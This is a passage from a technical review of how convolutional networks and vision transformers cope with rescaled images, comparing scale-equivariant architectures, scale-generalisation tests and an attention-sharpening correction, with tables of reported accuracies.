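On MNIST-scale, DISCO reduced the equivariance error of a single layer from the steerable network's 0.107 to 0.004, and the classification error from 1.68% to 1.52%. On STL-10, it cut classification error from 8.51% to 8.07%. Sosnovik and colleagues then stopped the numerical search early, which produced worse patterns for the √2 scale. As the equivariance error rose from 0.003 to 0.082 and then 0.240, the classification error rose from 8.07% to 8.25% and then 8.63%.

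This is the order one would expect if accurate rescaling helped, but the differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs. Worrall and Welling's network had zero equivariance error for its own scale factors, but its classification error on MNIST-scale was 1.97%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 2.02%. Its scales are a factor of two apart, so most of the digits' sizes fall between them.

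### Removing aliasing from the whole network

DISCO corrects the filters, but nonlinearities and pooling can still cause aliasing. In *Truly Scale-Equivariant Deep Nets with Fourier Layers*, Rahman and Yeh (2023) apply an ideal low-pass filter before shrinking an image, so the small image contains exactly the low frequencies of the large one.

Let X[k] be the strength of the input's frequency k, measured in cycles across the whole image, and Y[k] the same for the output. The network is exactly equivariant if each Y[k] depends only on input frequencies up to k. It then computes the same low frequencies for the original and shrunken images, because shrinking removed none of the input frequencies that those outputs depend on.

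Convolution meets this condition because it multiplies each frequency by its own weight, Y[k] = K[k] X[k]. ReLU violates it because it mixes high frequencies into low ones. To compute output frequency k, Rahman and Yeh delete all input frequencies above k, apply ReLU, and keep only frequency k of the result. They treat pooling the same way. In practice, they group the frequencies and enforce the condition only for a chosen list of resolutions.

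On MNIST-scale, Rahman and Yeh's whole trained network had an equivariance error of zero, compared with 0.44 for DISCO. DISCO's lower figure of 0.004 was for a single layer with random weights, which is evidently a poor guide to the error of a complete trained network. When Rahman and Yeh shrank the images with an ordinary Gaussian blur instead of the ideal filter, their error rose to 0.05.

Rahman and Yeh's network reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST-scale, compared with 98.6% for DISCO and 97.4% for an ordinary network. Its exact equivariance can't explain this lead, because replacing their special ReLU with the normal one raised the equivariance error from zero to 7.32 but did not lower accuracy, which went from 98.89% to 98.97%.

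The comparison on photographs was uneven because Rahman and Yeh's network received the small STL-10 images at their own resolution, while most of the other networks received them surrounded by black. Rahman and Yeh's network reached 73.3% accuracy, and the best of the others reached 58.4%. When Rahman and Yeh enlarged the small images instead of adding a border, the best of the others reached 67.2%, so the unfamiliar border accounted for more than half of the gap.

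This network is equivariant to changes in image resolution, but it is not guaranteed to be equivariant to changes in an object's size within the image. K[k] applies to k cycles across the image, so when the resolution falls, the filter shrinks along with the image. If a dog shrinks on a canvas of fixed size, its stripes have more cycles per image width, so different weights apply to them.

Rahman and Yeh also argue against full invariance. If a network must give the same answer at every resolution, it can use only the information that survives at the lowest one, in the extreme case a single average pixel. They prefer a network that does at least as well on a sharp image as on a shrunken copy. Their classifier produces a separate prediction for each resolution, and a term in its training loss penalises it whenever it does worse at a higher resolution. On MNIST-scale, it did at least as well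 on the larger image in 97% of comparisons, against 66% for an ordinary network.

### The computing cost

Copies of a filter add no weights, but the network must still apply each one. Training Xu and colleagues' six columns took six times as much computation as training one. Kanazawa and colleagues resized each input to six widths between 0.63 and 2 times the original. The number of positions where a filter is applied grows with the square of the width, so their layers needed about ten times as many filter applications as they would for the original size alone. About 40% of these were on the largest version of the input.

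Sosnovik and colleagues timed several designs in both of their papers. The table gives seconds for one pass through the training images.

| Network | Digits, 28 pixels | Digits, 56 pixels | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Rescaled filters (Xu and colleagues) | 15.3 | 22.8 | 110 |
| Rescaled inputs (Kanazawa and colleagues) | 18.4 | 33.1 | 55 |
| Spaced weights (Worrall and Welling) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 40 |
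| Steerable | 3.8 | 6.8 | 165 |
| DISCO | not given | not given | 50 |

The steerable network was as fast as the ordinary one on small digits but 16 times slower on photographs. The digit networks are so small that they probably leave much of the graphics processor idle, so there is room to run the extra copies. DISCO is faster than the steerable network because many of DISCO's weights are zero. In a system that tracks an object through a video, an ordinary network processed 56 frames per second, the steerable one 14 and DISCO 28, while the tracking score rose only from 0.67 to 0.68.

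If a layer computes every output scale from every input scale, the number of filter applications grows with the square of the number of scales. Rahman and Yeh's method avoids this quadratic growth, but it uses Fourier transforms, which run less efficiently on graphics processors than convolutions do, so it may be no faster in practice.

Other designs are meant to work without copies of each filter. Sun and Blu estimate the pattern's local size and orientation at each position, then adapt a single filter to match. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* adds a module to an existing network instead of replacing its filters. That paper reports higher accuracy for pretrained networks on ImageNet, even on photographs at their original scale. The classification tests of the filter-copy networks described here used images less than 100 pixels wide, so they don't show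 how much the copies would help a network trained on ImageNet.

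## Training on one object size and testing on others

Most comparisons between ordinary networks and networks with filter copies used the same range of object sizes in training and testing. An ordinary network can do well on such a test by learning separate features for small and large objects. It cannot do this if all the training objects have one size and the test objects have others. This is the strictest test of a network designed to handle scale, because any accuracy at new sizes must come mainly from the architecture. Researchers call success on it *scale generalisation*.

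### Digits over a sixteenfold range of sizes

Jansson and Lindeberg ran this test in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales* (2020) and in the longer study that extended it. They used MNIST Large Scale, a set of handwritten digits on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas. The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images, and are scaled to between half and eight times their original size. Above four times the original size, the canvas may cut off part of a digit.

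The ordinary network had eight convolutional layers with three-by-three filters, and four of the layers had a stride of two. With fewer layers, its receptive field would have been too small for the largest digits. Jansson and Lindeberg trained it on 50,000 digits, all at a single size of 1, 2 or 4 times the original, and tested it at closely spaced sizes over the whole range. For comparison, they also trained it on sizes spread between 1 and 4. The table gives the average accuracy over three ranges of test sizes, from three training runs each.

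| Training size | Tested at ½ to 1 | Tested at 1 to 4 | Tested at 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.26% | 50.78% | 11.85% |
| 2 | 27.87% | 79.88% | 26.08% |
| 4 | 11.45% | 54.35% | 82.59% |
| 1 to 4 | 88.23% | 99.09% | 73.98% |

Accuracy fell steeply once the test digits differed from the training size by more than a factor of about 1.4. The network trained at size 4 did barely better than guessing on digits from half the original size up to the original size. The network trained at size 1 classified 88% of the same small digits correctly, so lost detail cannot explain the failure.

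The last row shows that a network learns little about sizes outside its training range. Training on every size from 1 to 4 made the network almost perfect within that range. But on smaller digits it did no better than the network trained only at size 1, and on larger ones it did worse than the network trained only at size 4. Augmentation with random sizes would therefore have to cover every size the network needs to handle.

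### How to combine rescaled copies of an image

Jansson and Lindeberg compared this network with *scale-channel networks*, which resize the input to several sizes and process every copy with the same weights. Shrinking a digit at size 4 by a factor of four makes it look like a digit at size 1, so a network trained at size 1 should recognise it in that copy. Most versions used 17 copies covering the full range of sizes. The network applied to each copy had four convolutional layers and about 70,000 parameters, while the ordinary network had about 90,000.

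The four versions combined the results differently. One took the maximum of each class's score over all copies, and another took the average. A third concatenated the scores and passed them to a final layer with separate weights for each copy, much as Xu and colleagues' six-column network did with its features. In these three, every copy had the same number of pixels, so an enlarged copy kept only the centre of the image. Jansson and Lindeberg call this foveated processing, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The fourth version processed each enlarged copy in full and took the maximum over positions as well as copies.

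The table gives accuracy on digits between sizes 1 and 4. The middle column averages the results of training separately at sizes 1, 2 and 4.

| Network | Trained on one size | Trained on sizes 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over copies | 99.32% | 99.40% |
| Maximum over copies | 99.32% | 99.32% |
| Maximum over copies and positions | 97.60% | 98.82% |
| Ordinary | 61.67% | 99.09% |
| Concatenated copies | 59.00% | 99.33% |

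All five networks were within 0.6 points of one another when trained on varied sizes, but 40 points apart when trained on a single size. Testing on the sizes used in training can therefore hide almost all of the difference between invariant and non-invariant networks.

The concatenating network did no better than the ordinary one, even though it processed copies of each image at several sizes. When all the training digits have one size, the final layer's weights for some copies barely affect the training error, so training does not set them to useful values. A digit of a new size then produces its clearest scores in a copy whose weights are poor. Adding copies made the problem worse, so the result for training on a single size comes from a version with only three copies.

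Searching all positions caused a different problem, because an enlarged copy contains many partial views of a digit, and some may resemble another digit. One loop of an enlarged 8, for example, looks much like a 0. The training digits included few such views, and accuracy fell most on large digits. After training at size 2, the network that searched all positions correctly classified 69.28% of digits between sizes 4 and 8, compared with 96.55% for the network that averaged over foveated copies.

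The two successful versions generalised only across the range of sizes their copies covered. Reducing the step between copies from a factor of 2 to √2 improved accuracy considerably, but reducing it further to the fourth root of 2 added very little.

Jansson and Lindeberg also tested the approach on CIFAR-10, with training images at their original size and test images rescaled by factors between ½ and 2. This comparison is cleaner than the one on digits because the ordinary network had the same layers as the network shared by the copies. At half size, the ordinary network's accuracy was about 40%, while taking the maximum or average over copies gave more than 70%. At double size, the accuracies were about 30% and 50%. The networks received the same test images, so lost detail does not explain the gaps, but it limits the accuracy any of them could achieve. A halved image is only 16 pixels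 wide, and a doubled one loses three quarters of its area at the edges.

### Filters built from Gaussian derivatives

Perzanowski and Lindeberg widen the filters instead of resizing the image. Each filter is a weighted sum of derivatives of a Gaussian, the bell curve

g_σ(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)/(2πσ²).

Its first derivatives respond to edges and its second derivatives to bars and spots. With subscripts for horizontal and vertical derivatives, a filter of width σ is

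w_σ = σ(c₁ gₓ + c₂ gᵧ) + σ²(c₃ gₓₓ + 2c₄ gₓᵧ + c₅ gᵧᵧ).

The network learns only the five weights c₁ to c₅. The factors σ and σ² are the *scale normalisation*. Widening a Gaussian makes its slopes gentler, so without these factors a wide filter would respond more weakly than a narrow one does to the same pattern enlarged in proportion.

To see the effect of enlargement, compare the filter with a copy S times as wide. The wider Gaussian is S² times lower at corresponding points, and each derivative divides it by S once more. The normalisation multiplies by S once per derivative, which leaves S² w_{Sσ}(St) = w_σ(t). The filters thus follow the same rule as the rescaled copies in other networks. If f_S is the image f enlarged S times, the substitution used for those copies gives

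(f_S ∗ w_{Sσ})(Sp) = (f ∗ w_σ)(p).

If the image and the filter both grow by a factor of S, the response at the corresponding point stays the same. ReLU and batch normalisation preserve this property. So do skip connections, because they add values that are equal at corresponding points. The property therefore holds through any number of layers, as long as all their filters grow by the same factor.

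The full network consists of six copies of an 18-layer network, all with the same learned weights. The width of the first-layer filters differs between copies, from 0.35 to 2 pixels, with each width √2 times the previous one. Within each copy, the filters get wider with depth, so deeper layers have larger receptive fields without strides, which avoids aliasing from downsampling.

Because the copies' widths increase in steps of √2, exact invariance could hold only for enlargements by powers of √2. Perzanowski and Lindeberg tested nine sizes, each larger than the last by a factor of the fourth root of 2, so four of the nine fall between two copies. Accuracy mostly did not dip at those four sizes. Adding copies at intermediate widths after training, with the same weights, helped only slightly.

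### Scale selection and pooling

When an object grows, the copy with the strongest response should change in proportion. This principle, *scale selection*, comes from older computer vision, and a round spot shows how it works. Let the spot's brightness be exp(−(x² + y²)/2a²), where a is its width. The filter −σ²(gₓₓ + gᵧᵧ), one of those the network can learn, gives a response at the centre of the spot of

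2a²σ²/(a² + σ²)².

This is largest when σ = a, so the filter width that gives the maximum indicates the spot's size. The maximum is ½ for spots of any size, while a filter half or twice as wide as the spot gives only 0.32.

The trained networks apply the same principle to class scores. For each class, they first reduce a copy's score map to one number, taking either its central value or its maximum over positions. They then combine the six numbers z₁ to z₆ in one of three ways:

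- the maximum of the numbers
- *logsumexp*, log(exp z₁ + … + exp z₆), a smooth approximation to the maximum
- the average of the numbers

An invented set of scores shows how the three behave as an object grows.

| Object | Scores of the six copies | Maximum | Logsumexp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 0 1 4 1 0 0 | 4 | 4.14 | 1 |
| One step larger | 0 0 1 4 1 0 | 4 | 4.14 | 1 |
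| Three steps larger | 0 0 0 0 1 4 | 4 | 4.12 | 0.83 |

All three results stay constant while the scores shift from one copy to the next, because none of them depends on which copy produced which score. Once some scores shift past the last copy, the average drops first.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg found the same weakness in practice, with averaging depending more than the other methods on having spare copies with wide filters. Taking the maximum was more sensitive to lost detail in small images, and logsumexp was the most reliable across datasets. With all three methods, the filter width of the copies that contributed most to the classifications grew roughly in proportion to the size of the test images, though averaging spread the contribution over more copies.

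### Clothing, animals and vehicles at nine sizes

Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained on images of the original size and tested on copies rescaled by factors between ½ and 2. They used three datasets with ten classes each:

- Fashion-MNIST contains centred items of clothing on a black canvas 72 pixels wide.
- CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, here on a canvas 64 pixels wide.
- STL-10 photographs keep their usual width of 96 pixels in training but appear on a canvas of 192 pixels in testing.

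Mirror images of the photographs filled any empty space on the canvas. Unlike Jansson and Lindeberg's test, this CIFAR-10 test kept the whole photograph visible at double size.

On Fashion-MNIST, the network reached 94.3% accuracy at the training size, and its accuracy stayed almost the same at other sizes, dropping slightly for the smallest items. On CIFAR-10, it reached 92.2% to 92.5%, depending on the pooling method. An earlier, shallower Gaussian derivative network without skip connections was about 7 points less accurate at the training size and up to 12 points less accurate on larger images. Both networks had copies at several scales, so accuracy at new sizes depended on good features as well as invariance.

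On STL-10, accuracy was 88.2% to 89.5% at the training size. With maximum or logsumexp pooling, it did not fall as the images grew to double size, but at half size all three methods lost roughly 9 to 11.5 percentage points. Perzanowski and Lindeberg suspect that the coarse pixel grid and the mirrored surroundings caused this loss. Training may also be partly responsible, because accuracy on small images improved on all three datasets, most clearly on STL-10, when they trained a single copy first and then continued with all six.

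A single copy of the Gaussian derivative network, with the same kind of filters at one set of widths, served as the closest comparison with an ordinary network. Its accuracy dropped sharply on all three datasets when test objects were larger or smaller than those in training. The drop was least steep on STL-10, perhaps because its training photographs already show objects at various distances. Since the design differed from the full network's only in the number of copies, this is good evidence that smooth filters and the absence of strides are not enough for scale generalisation.

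The special filters reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary images. On the unmodified STL-10 test, a single copy with 2.1 million parameters reached 89.36%. That is between WideResNet and the best steerable network from Sosnovik and colleagues, which both have about five times as many parameters. Without label smoothing, a training method that discourages overconfident predictions, accuracy fell to 88.05%, just below WideResNet.

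### A comparison with DISCO

Perzanowski and Lindeberg also trained DISCO, the network with numerically optimised filter copies, on the same three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the larger of two DISCO versions was almost 4 percentage points more accurate than their own network at the training size. It was less accurate than their network when the images were larger or smaller by a factor of about 1.4 or more, and its accuracy fell fastest on large images. The smaller version's accuracy varied less with image size but was lower at the training size.

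The limited range of DISCO's filter copies, which cover only a factor of two in width, does not seem to explain this, because covering a factor of four brought no meaningful improvement. Enlarging the input, or removing some of the downsampling, raised the smaller version's accuracy on small images by up to about 10 points and lowered it on large images by a similar amount. The network therefore still worked best at a particular size, which is consistent with the large equivariance error that Rahman and Yeh measured in a trained DISCO network.

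The comparison on STL-10 is less clear because the canvas was twice as wide in testing as in training. Cropping the test images to the training width raised the larger DISCO network's accuracy by about 6 points at the original size, and the Gaussian derivative network's by about 3, so some of DISCO's errors came from the unfamiliar canvas. Perzanowski and Lindeberg also designed and tuned their own network for this test, and they acknowledge that DISCO might need more tuning.

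### Traffic signs and aerial photographs

Altstidl and colleagues' test images include traffic signs in 16 classes and objects in aerial photographs in 9 classes. The objects are between 17 and 64 pixels long and lie at random positions in images 64 pixels wide, with their real surroundings. Training used only small objects (17 to 32 pixels), medium ones (33 to 48) or large ones (49 to 64), and testing used all sizes. Training on a range of sizes makes the task slightly easier than training at exactly one size, but the training set had only 25 different objects per class.

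Perzanowski and Lindeberg's new network was only marginally more accurate than their earlier one at the training sizes but clearly more accurate at the others. Its accuracy also varied less with size than that of DISCO, the steerable network and a third design called PixelPool, for which Altstidl and colleagues had published results. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't give their numerical values.

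Some of the images with small traffic signs also contained signs from other classes in the background. Accuracy was only slightly lower on these small signs, so the network seems to have usually relied on the main sign.

### Size and blur

Shaska compared three networks that differ only in how they normalise Gaussian derivatives, and showed that a network can be invariant to size and still fail on blurred images. If the image and the filter both grow by a factor of S, the unnormalised first, second and third derivatives at a point (f₁, f₂ and f₃) shrink by factors of S, S² and S³.

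The *scale-normalised* network corrects this with the filter width, multiplying the derivatives by σ, σ² and σ³, as Perzanowski and Lindeberg do. The *graded* network uses the derivatives themselves. It computes

ρ = √(‖f₁‖² + ‖f₂‖ + ‖f₃‖^(2/3)),

where ‖f₁‖ is the overall strength of the first derivatives, and so on. Every term under the root shrinks by S², so ρ shrinks by S. Dividing f₁ by ρ, f₂ by ρ² and f₃ by ρ³ therefore gives values that do not depend on S, without using σ. The *equal-grades* network divides all the derivatives by the same number, so the balance between them still changes with size.

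Blur affects these methods differently. Blurring an image with a Gaussian of width b and then applying a filter of width σ is the same as applying a filter of width √(σ² + b²) to the sharp image. If both widths are 2 pixels, the effective width is 2.83 pixels. The graded network then gets the values a 2.83-pixel filter would produce on the sharp image, which are similar to those its wider filters produce in training. The scale-normalised network multiplies by powers of 2 instead of powers of 2.83, so its first derivatives are 71% of the right strength and its second derivatives are 50%.

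Shaska trained the networks on sharp handwritten digits at one size. The graded network kept at least 92% accuracy over a fourfold range of sizes, while the equal-grades network lost up to 41 points. With a two-pixel blur, the graded network was 88.4% accurate and the scale-normalised network was 66.2% accurate. On sharp digits, the scale-normalised network was about one point more accurate.

Robustness to blur depends on more than normalisation. An earlier Gaussian derivative network by Lindeberg kept 91.5% accuracy under the same blur, more than the graded network did. Replacing the normalisation in its first layer with the graded version raised its accuracy to 95.1%. The graded version has a weakness in nearly uniform areas, where all the derivatives are close to zero, because dividing by a tiny ρ can turn two almost identical patches into very different values.

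A network invariant only to size could therefore still misclassify a small image stretched to its usual input size.

### From centred objects to whole scenes

The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Perzanowski and Lindeberg take their scores from the centre of the image, so they depend on the object being centred. The foveated networks of Jansson and Lindeberg have a similar limit, because an enlarged copy of the image can cut off a small object near the edge. On STL-10, taking the maximum over positions removed the need for exact centring, but Perzanowski and Lindeberg had discarded about a tenth of the photographs, including most of those in which the object was blurry, poorly lit, badly off-centre or obscured.

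Resizing a photograph shrinks the object and its background together and fills the rest of the canvas with black or mirror images, whereas a camera moved farther away would record new surroundings and a slightly different perspective. The photographs also covered only a fourfold range of sizes, a small part of the range in natural scenes.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg made a first attempt at scenes with several objects. They kept the score maps of all the copies and looked for local maxima across position and scale. They treated each maximum as a possible object, with its position and scale giving the object's location and size. The network, trained on single objects, found cats, dogs and a car in three photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They did not measure accuracy over a larger set of scenes.

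None of these experiments used the full ImageNet collection. Memory already limited training on STL-10, where the network could process only 17 images of 96 by 96 pixels at a time. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than five times as many pixels, and the network has no strides to reduce their number.

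## Vision transformers under rescaling

A vision transformer classifies images without the stacks of small sliding filters that define a convolutional network. If it also fails on rescaled images, those filters cannot be the only cause of the failures.

### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer cuts its input into square patches, usually 16 pixels wide, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a *token*. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, and enlarging it to 896 × 896 gives 56 × 56 = 3,136. The patches stay the same size, so a dog that was 7.5 patches wide becomes 30 patches wide, and each patch shows a smaller piece of it.

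The later layers combine the tokens by *attention*. For each token, the network computes a score sⱼ for every token j and turns the scores into weights,

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σ exp(sₖ),

which add up to one. It then averages the contents vⱼ of all the tokens with these weights. Between attention steps, it transforms each token separately, as a single-pixel filter would. Many networks add a *class token*, which belongs to no patch, and compute the class scores from its final value.

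Attention has no fixed width in pixels, because it can connect any two patches. A larger number of tokens need not disturb it either. If every patch appeared m times, the average would be

Σ m exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ m exp(sₖ) = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(sₖ),

the same as before. But a real enlargement doesn't copy patches. It spreads the content of each one over several new patches. The step that turns patches into tokens is a convolution with a filter 16 pixels wide and a stride of 16, so the problem of fixed filter size remains in the first layer.

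### Eleven classifiers at sixteen times the tokens

In *Spread Too Thin*, Bruce (2026) tested eleven public ImageNet classifiers on images up to four times as wide as those used in training, and so with up to sixteen times as many patches. Nine had been trained at 224 pixels and two at 256. Bruce made one set of test images by enlarging training-size crops with interpolation, and the other by resizing the original photographs directly to the larger size, which keeps any extra detail they contain.

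The table shows top-1 accuracy on the enlarged crops, before and after a correction that multiplies the attention scores. The last two columns show the share of the lost accuracy that the correction recovered. S, B and L stand for small, base and large networks.

| Classifier | Training size | 16 times the tokens | Corrected | Recovered, crops | Recovered, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 31.3% | 53.2% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
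| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 59.7% | 67.1% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DeiT III-B | 83.8% | 64.9% | 67.8% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| AugReg ViT-S | 81.4% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 85.1% | 46.3% | 45.6% | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| AugReg ViT-L | 85.8% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| RoPE ViT-S | 81.2% | 24.3% | 37.5% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| RoPE ViT-B | 83.7% | 56.9% | 67.4% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| RoPE-Mixed ViT-B | 83.8% | 49.6% | 63.2% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
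| ViT-M, 4 registers | 83.5% | 60.9% | 65.0% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| ViT-Betwixt, 4 registers | 83.7% | 52.3% | 55.6% | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Before the correction, the losses ranged from 13.8 points for AugReg ViT-L to 56.9 for RoPE ViT-S. An enlarged crop contains the same detail as the crop it came from, so missing detail can't explain these losses. Unfamiliar blur may explain some of the loss. DeiT-S reached 41.2% on the resized originals, 10 points more than on the crops, although only 448 of the 50,000 validation photographs have full detail at 896 pixels.

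Training also affects how many points a model loses. DeiT-B, DeiT III-B and AugReg2 ViT-B each have 87 million parameters and represent patch positions in the same general way, but they lost 22.3, 18.9 and 38.8 points. They differ mainly in their training.

These results don't show that transformers handle enlargement worse than convolutional networks. Touvron and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 lost only 0.4 points when the input width doubled, but they did not test it at four times the training width.

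### Why attention spreads

Attention weights always add up to one, so more tokens share the same total. Suppose one token receives half of the attention at 224 pixels and the 196 others share the rest equally. If the scores stay the same but the number of other tokens grows to 3,136, the first token's share falls from 1/2 to 1/17, or about 6%.

Patches that match an attention query may avoid this dilution, because enlarging the image also produces more of them. But it does not add class tokens or *registers*, which are extra tokens that some networks use to store information about the whole image.

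Bruce measured the spread in the six classifiers at the top of the table. If the patch scores keep the same distribution, the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all patches should grow in proportion to their number, n. It grew roughly as n to a power between 0.77 and 0.91, while the highest score barely changed. The growth was close to proportional in the first third of the layers and slower in the last third, so the trained networks partly compensated for the extra patches.

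Registers also lost attention as the number of tokens grew. In small networks that Bruce trained for comparison, the odds of attention going to a register fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of tokens, but in public networks they fell more slowly. In DINOv2, which was trained on images up to 518 pixels wide, doubling the number of tokens reduced the odds by only 4% to 5% between 224 and 336 pixels, but by 22% to 29% above 518 pixels. Training over a range of resolutions seems to have nearly removed this loss within that range but not beyond it, which resembles what convolutional networks learn from varied object sizes.

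### Multiplying the attention scores

Multiplying every score by the same number above one sharpens attention, since it widens the gaps between high and low scores. Bruce's correction uses

λ = ln N/ln N₀,

where N₀ is the number of tokens in training and N the number in testing. For 197 and 3,137 tokens, including the class token, λ is 1.52. It requires no training and changes nothing at the training resolution.

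The earlier example shows where the formula comes from. Let g be the gap between the favoured token's score and the score of each of its n₀ competitors. The odds of attention going to the favoured token are exp(g)/n₀. With n competitors and every score multiplied by c, they become exp(cg)/n. The odds stay the same if

c = 1 + ln(n/n₀)/g.

A token with half of the attention has a gap of g = ln n₀, which gives c = ln n/ln n₀, almost exactly λ. A token with 99.5% of the attention among 196 competitors has twice that gap and needs a multiplier of only 1.26. So no single multiplier is exactly right for all the attention in a network.

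With sixteen times as many tokens, the correction raised accuracy for ten of the eleven classifiers on crops and for all eleven on originals. It recovered a median of 23% of the lost accuracy on crops and 33% on originals, but no classifier regained the accuracy it had at its training resolution.

With twice as many tokens, seven of the eleven corrected classifiers were more accurate on resized originals than at their training resolution. Seven were also more accurate without the correction, so the usual gain from testing somewhat above the training resolution explains much of the improvement.

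The correction needs to grow with the number of tokens. Bruce tested whether the networks work better with sharper attention at any size by choosing the best fixed multiplier for each network at the training resolution. This multiplier gave no clear gain at that resolution, and the comparison networks were 4.2 points more accurate with λ than with the fixed multiplier at sixteen times the tokens.

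AugReg2 ViT-B was the exception on crops, where λ lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points. A multiplier of 1.2 worked much better, plausibly because this network had the largest typical gap at the training size between the top patch and the rest. The formula gives a smaller multiplier for a larger gap, but its values are too high. For the typical gaps in the five networks for which Bruce found the best multiplier, it gives 2.1 to 2.6, whereas multipliers of 1.2 to 1.7 worked best.

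Bruce also tried correcting only the class token and registers. If the number of patches grows m-fold, adding ln m to the scores of these tokens multiplies their exponentials by m, which exactly restores their share of attention if every patch appears m times. This raised AugReg2 ViT-B's accuracy on crops by 19.6 points. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 16.4 points for three of the other six networks tested and fell by 1.5 to 2.2 points for the remaining three. Different networks therefore seem to lose accuracy for partly different reasons.

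On this evidence, dilution cannot account for all of the lost accuracy. In the comparison networks, multiplying the scores undid only 17% to 26% of the increase in spread and moved the class token's attention even further from its pattern at 224 pixels. Bruce does not settle why the correction helps beyond countering the dilution. Some of the accuracy that neither correction recovers may be lost because the fixed patch filter receives a piece of the scene only a quarter as wide as in training, but the experiments did not isolate that cause.

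### Stable features with a new classifier at each size

In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much steadier results for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features at four resolutions. The number of patches grows ninefold from 256 to 768 pixels.

| Input width | DINOv3-S | DINOv3-B | DINOv3-L |
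|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 77.31% | 83.56% | 86.40% |
| 384 pixels | 78.43% | 84.14% | 86.67% |
| 512 pixels | 78.81% | 84.15% | 86.67% |
| 768 pixels | 78.55% | 84.08% | 86.74% |

Accuracy varied by 1.5 points for the small network and by only 0.3 for the large one. However, each entry in the table comes from a separate classifier trained at that resolution, so the features could change considerably between 256 and 768 pixels as long as a linear classifier could still separate the classes at each size. The table doesn't show how a classifier trained at 256 pixels would perform at 768.

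A convolutional network can also look stable under this kind of test. When Touvron and colleagues retrained only the final linear layer of their ResNet-50 for each resolution, its accuracy stayed between 77.1% and 78.9% at every size they tested from 224 to 448 pixels.

Problems with the features can still lower accuracy after the classifier is retrained. Song and colleagues also tested Perceiver IO, a design that compresses all patches into 256 tokens. They had trained their version on images from 256 to 768 pixels wide, yet its accuracy fell from 79.49% at 256 pixels to 77.19% at 768. DINOv3's features evidently keep useful class information over this range, even if they are not invariant.

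### Resizing the object but not the background

*Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* rescaled the labelled objects in ImageNet images rather than changing the images' resolution. Software outlined each object, cut it out, filled in the background behind it, and pasted the object back at 0.7 to 1.3 times its original size. The number of tokens stayed the same, so dilution could not affect the results.

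The study added a module that estimates how to stretch and squeeze different parts of a feature map to bring objects to a standard size. The module applies its estimate, makes a new estimate from the result, and repeats until the estimates settle. The table gives the accuracy of Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, with and without the module.

| Size of object | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
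|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 74.66% | 76.44% | 78.07% | 79.55% | 79.48% | 78.88% | 78.53% |
| With the module | 75.31% | 77.04% | 78.65% | 79.86% | 79.60% | 79.05% | 78.73% |

Without the module, shrinking the object to 0.7 times its size lowered the score by 4.9 points, while enlarging it to 1.3 times lowered it by 1.0. Part of this difference may come from the editing, because shrinking the object exposes artificial background and enlarging it does not. With the module, shrinking the object to 0.7 still lowered the score by 4.6 points. The module raised the score by 0.65 points at that size and by nearly half as much at the original size, so better handling of scale may not explain the whole gain.

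The study also measured an invariance error, the average squared difference between a network's outputs for an image and its rescaled versions. The comparison networks received further training on locally rescaled images but did not have the module. Errors in the table are multiplied by 100, and accuracies are averages over all object sizes.

| Network | Accuracy without module | Accuracy with module | Error without module | Error with module |
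|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 80.15% | 80.36% | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| DeiT | 69.06% | 69.27% | 11.12 | 11.08 |
| Swin | 77.96% | 78.32% | 8.92 | 8.82 |
| BEiT | 84.66% | 85.08% | 6.27 | 6.24 |

The module reduced the error by about 1% or less. Training on rescaled images reduced it even less, since the errors without it were 8.18 for ViT, 8.93 for Swin and 6.29 for BEiT. Both used only 10,000 training images and a very low learning rate, which may have left little room for improvement.

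The module helped much more on images of three handwritten digits, each resized separately by a factor between 0.4 and 2. It reduced ViT's error from 13.33 to 5.04 and raised its accuracy from 91.2% to 95.6%. It also reduced a ResNet's error from 13.71 to 6.13. Without the module, the ResNet and ViT had nearly the same error, while Swin's was 5.44. On this task, the choice between convolution and attention did not determine how much a network's output changed with object size.

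### Transformers without aliasing

Moving an image by less than a patch changes the contents of every patch, so a transformer can be as sensitive to small shifts as a convolutional network with strides. *Alias-Free ViT* combines the smoother downsampling and nonlinearities developed for convolutional networks with a form of attention that compares whole feature maps instead of pairs of positions. Each comparison sums the product of two maps over all positions, so shifting both maps together doesn't change the sum.

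The new design made the same prediction for 99.4% of ImageNet photographs after a random half-pixel circular shift, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary version of the same small transformer. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 81.8% compared with 82.0%.

These tests covered shifts, not rescaling. The design probably also makes the output change less abruptly when an image is slightly enlarged, but the convolutions that produce its tokens still have filters of fixed width.

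### Small resizes in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image. Many recent models choose the number of tokens, or divide the image into tiles, according to its dimensions, so one extra pixel can change the whole arrangement. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a one-pixel difference in height changed the number of tiles from four to two and the model's answer from "24" to "1".

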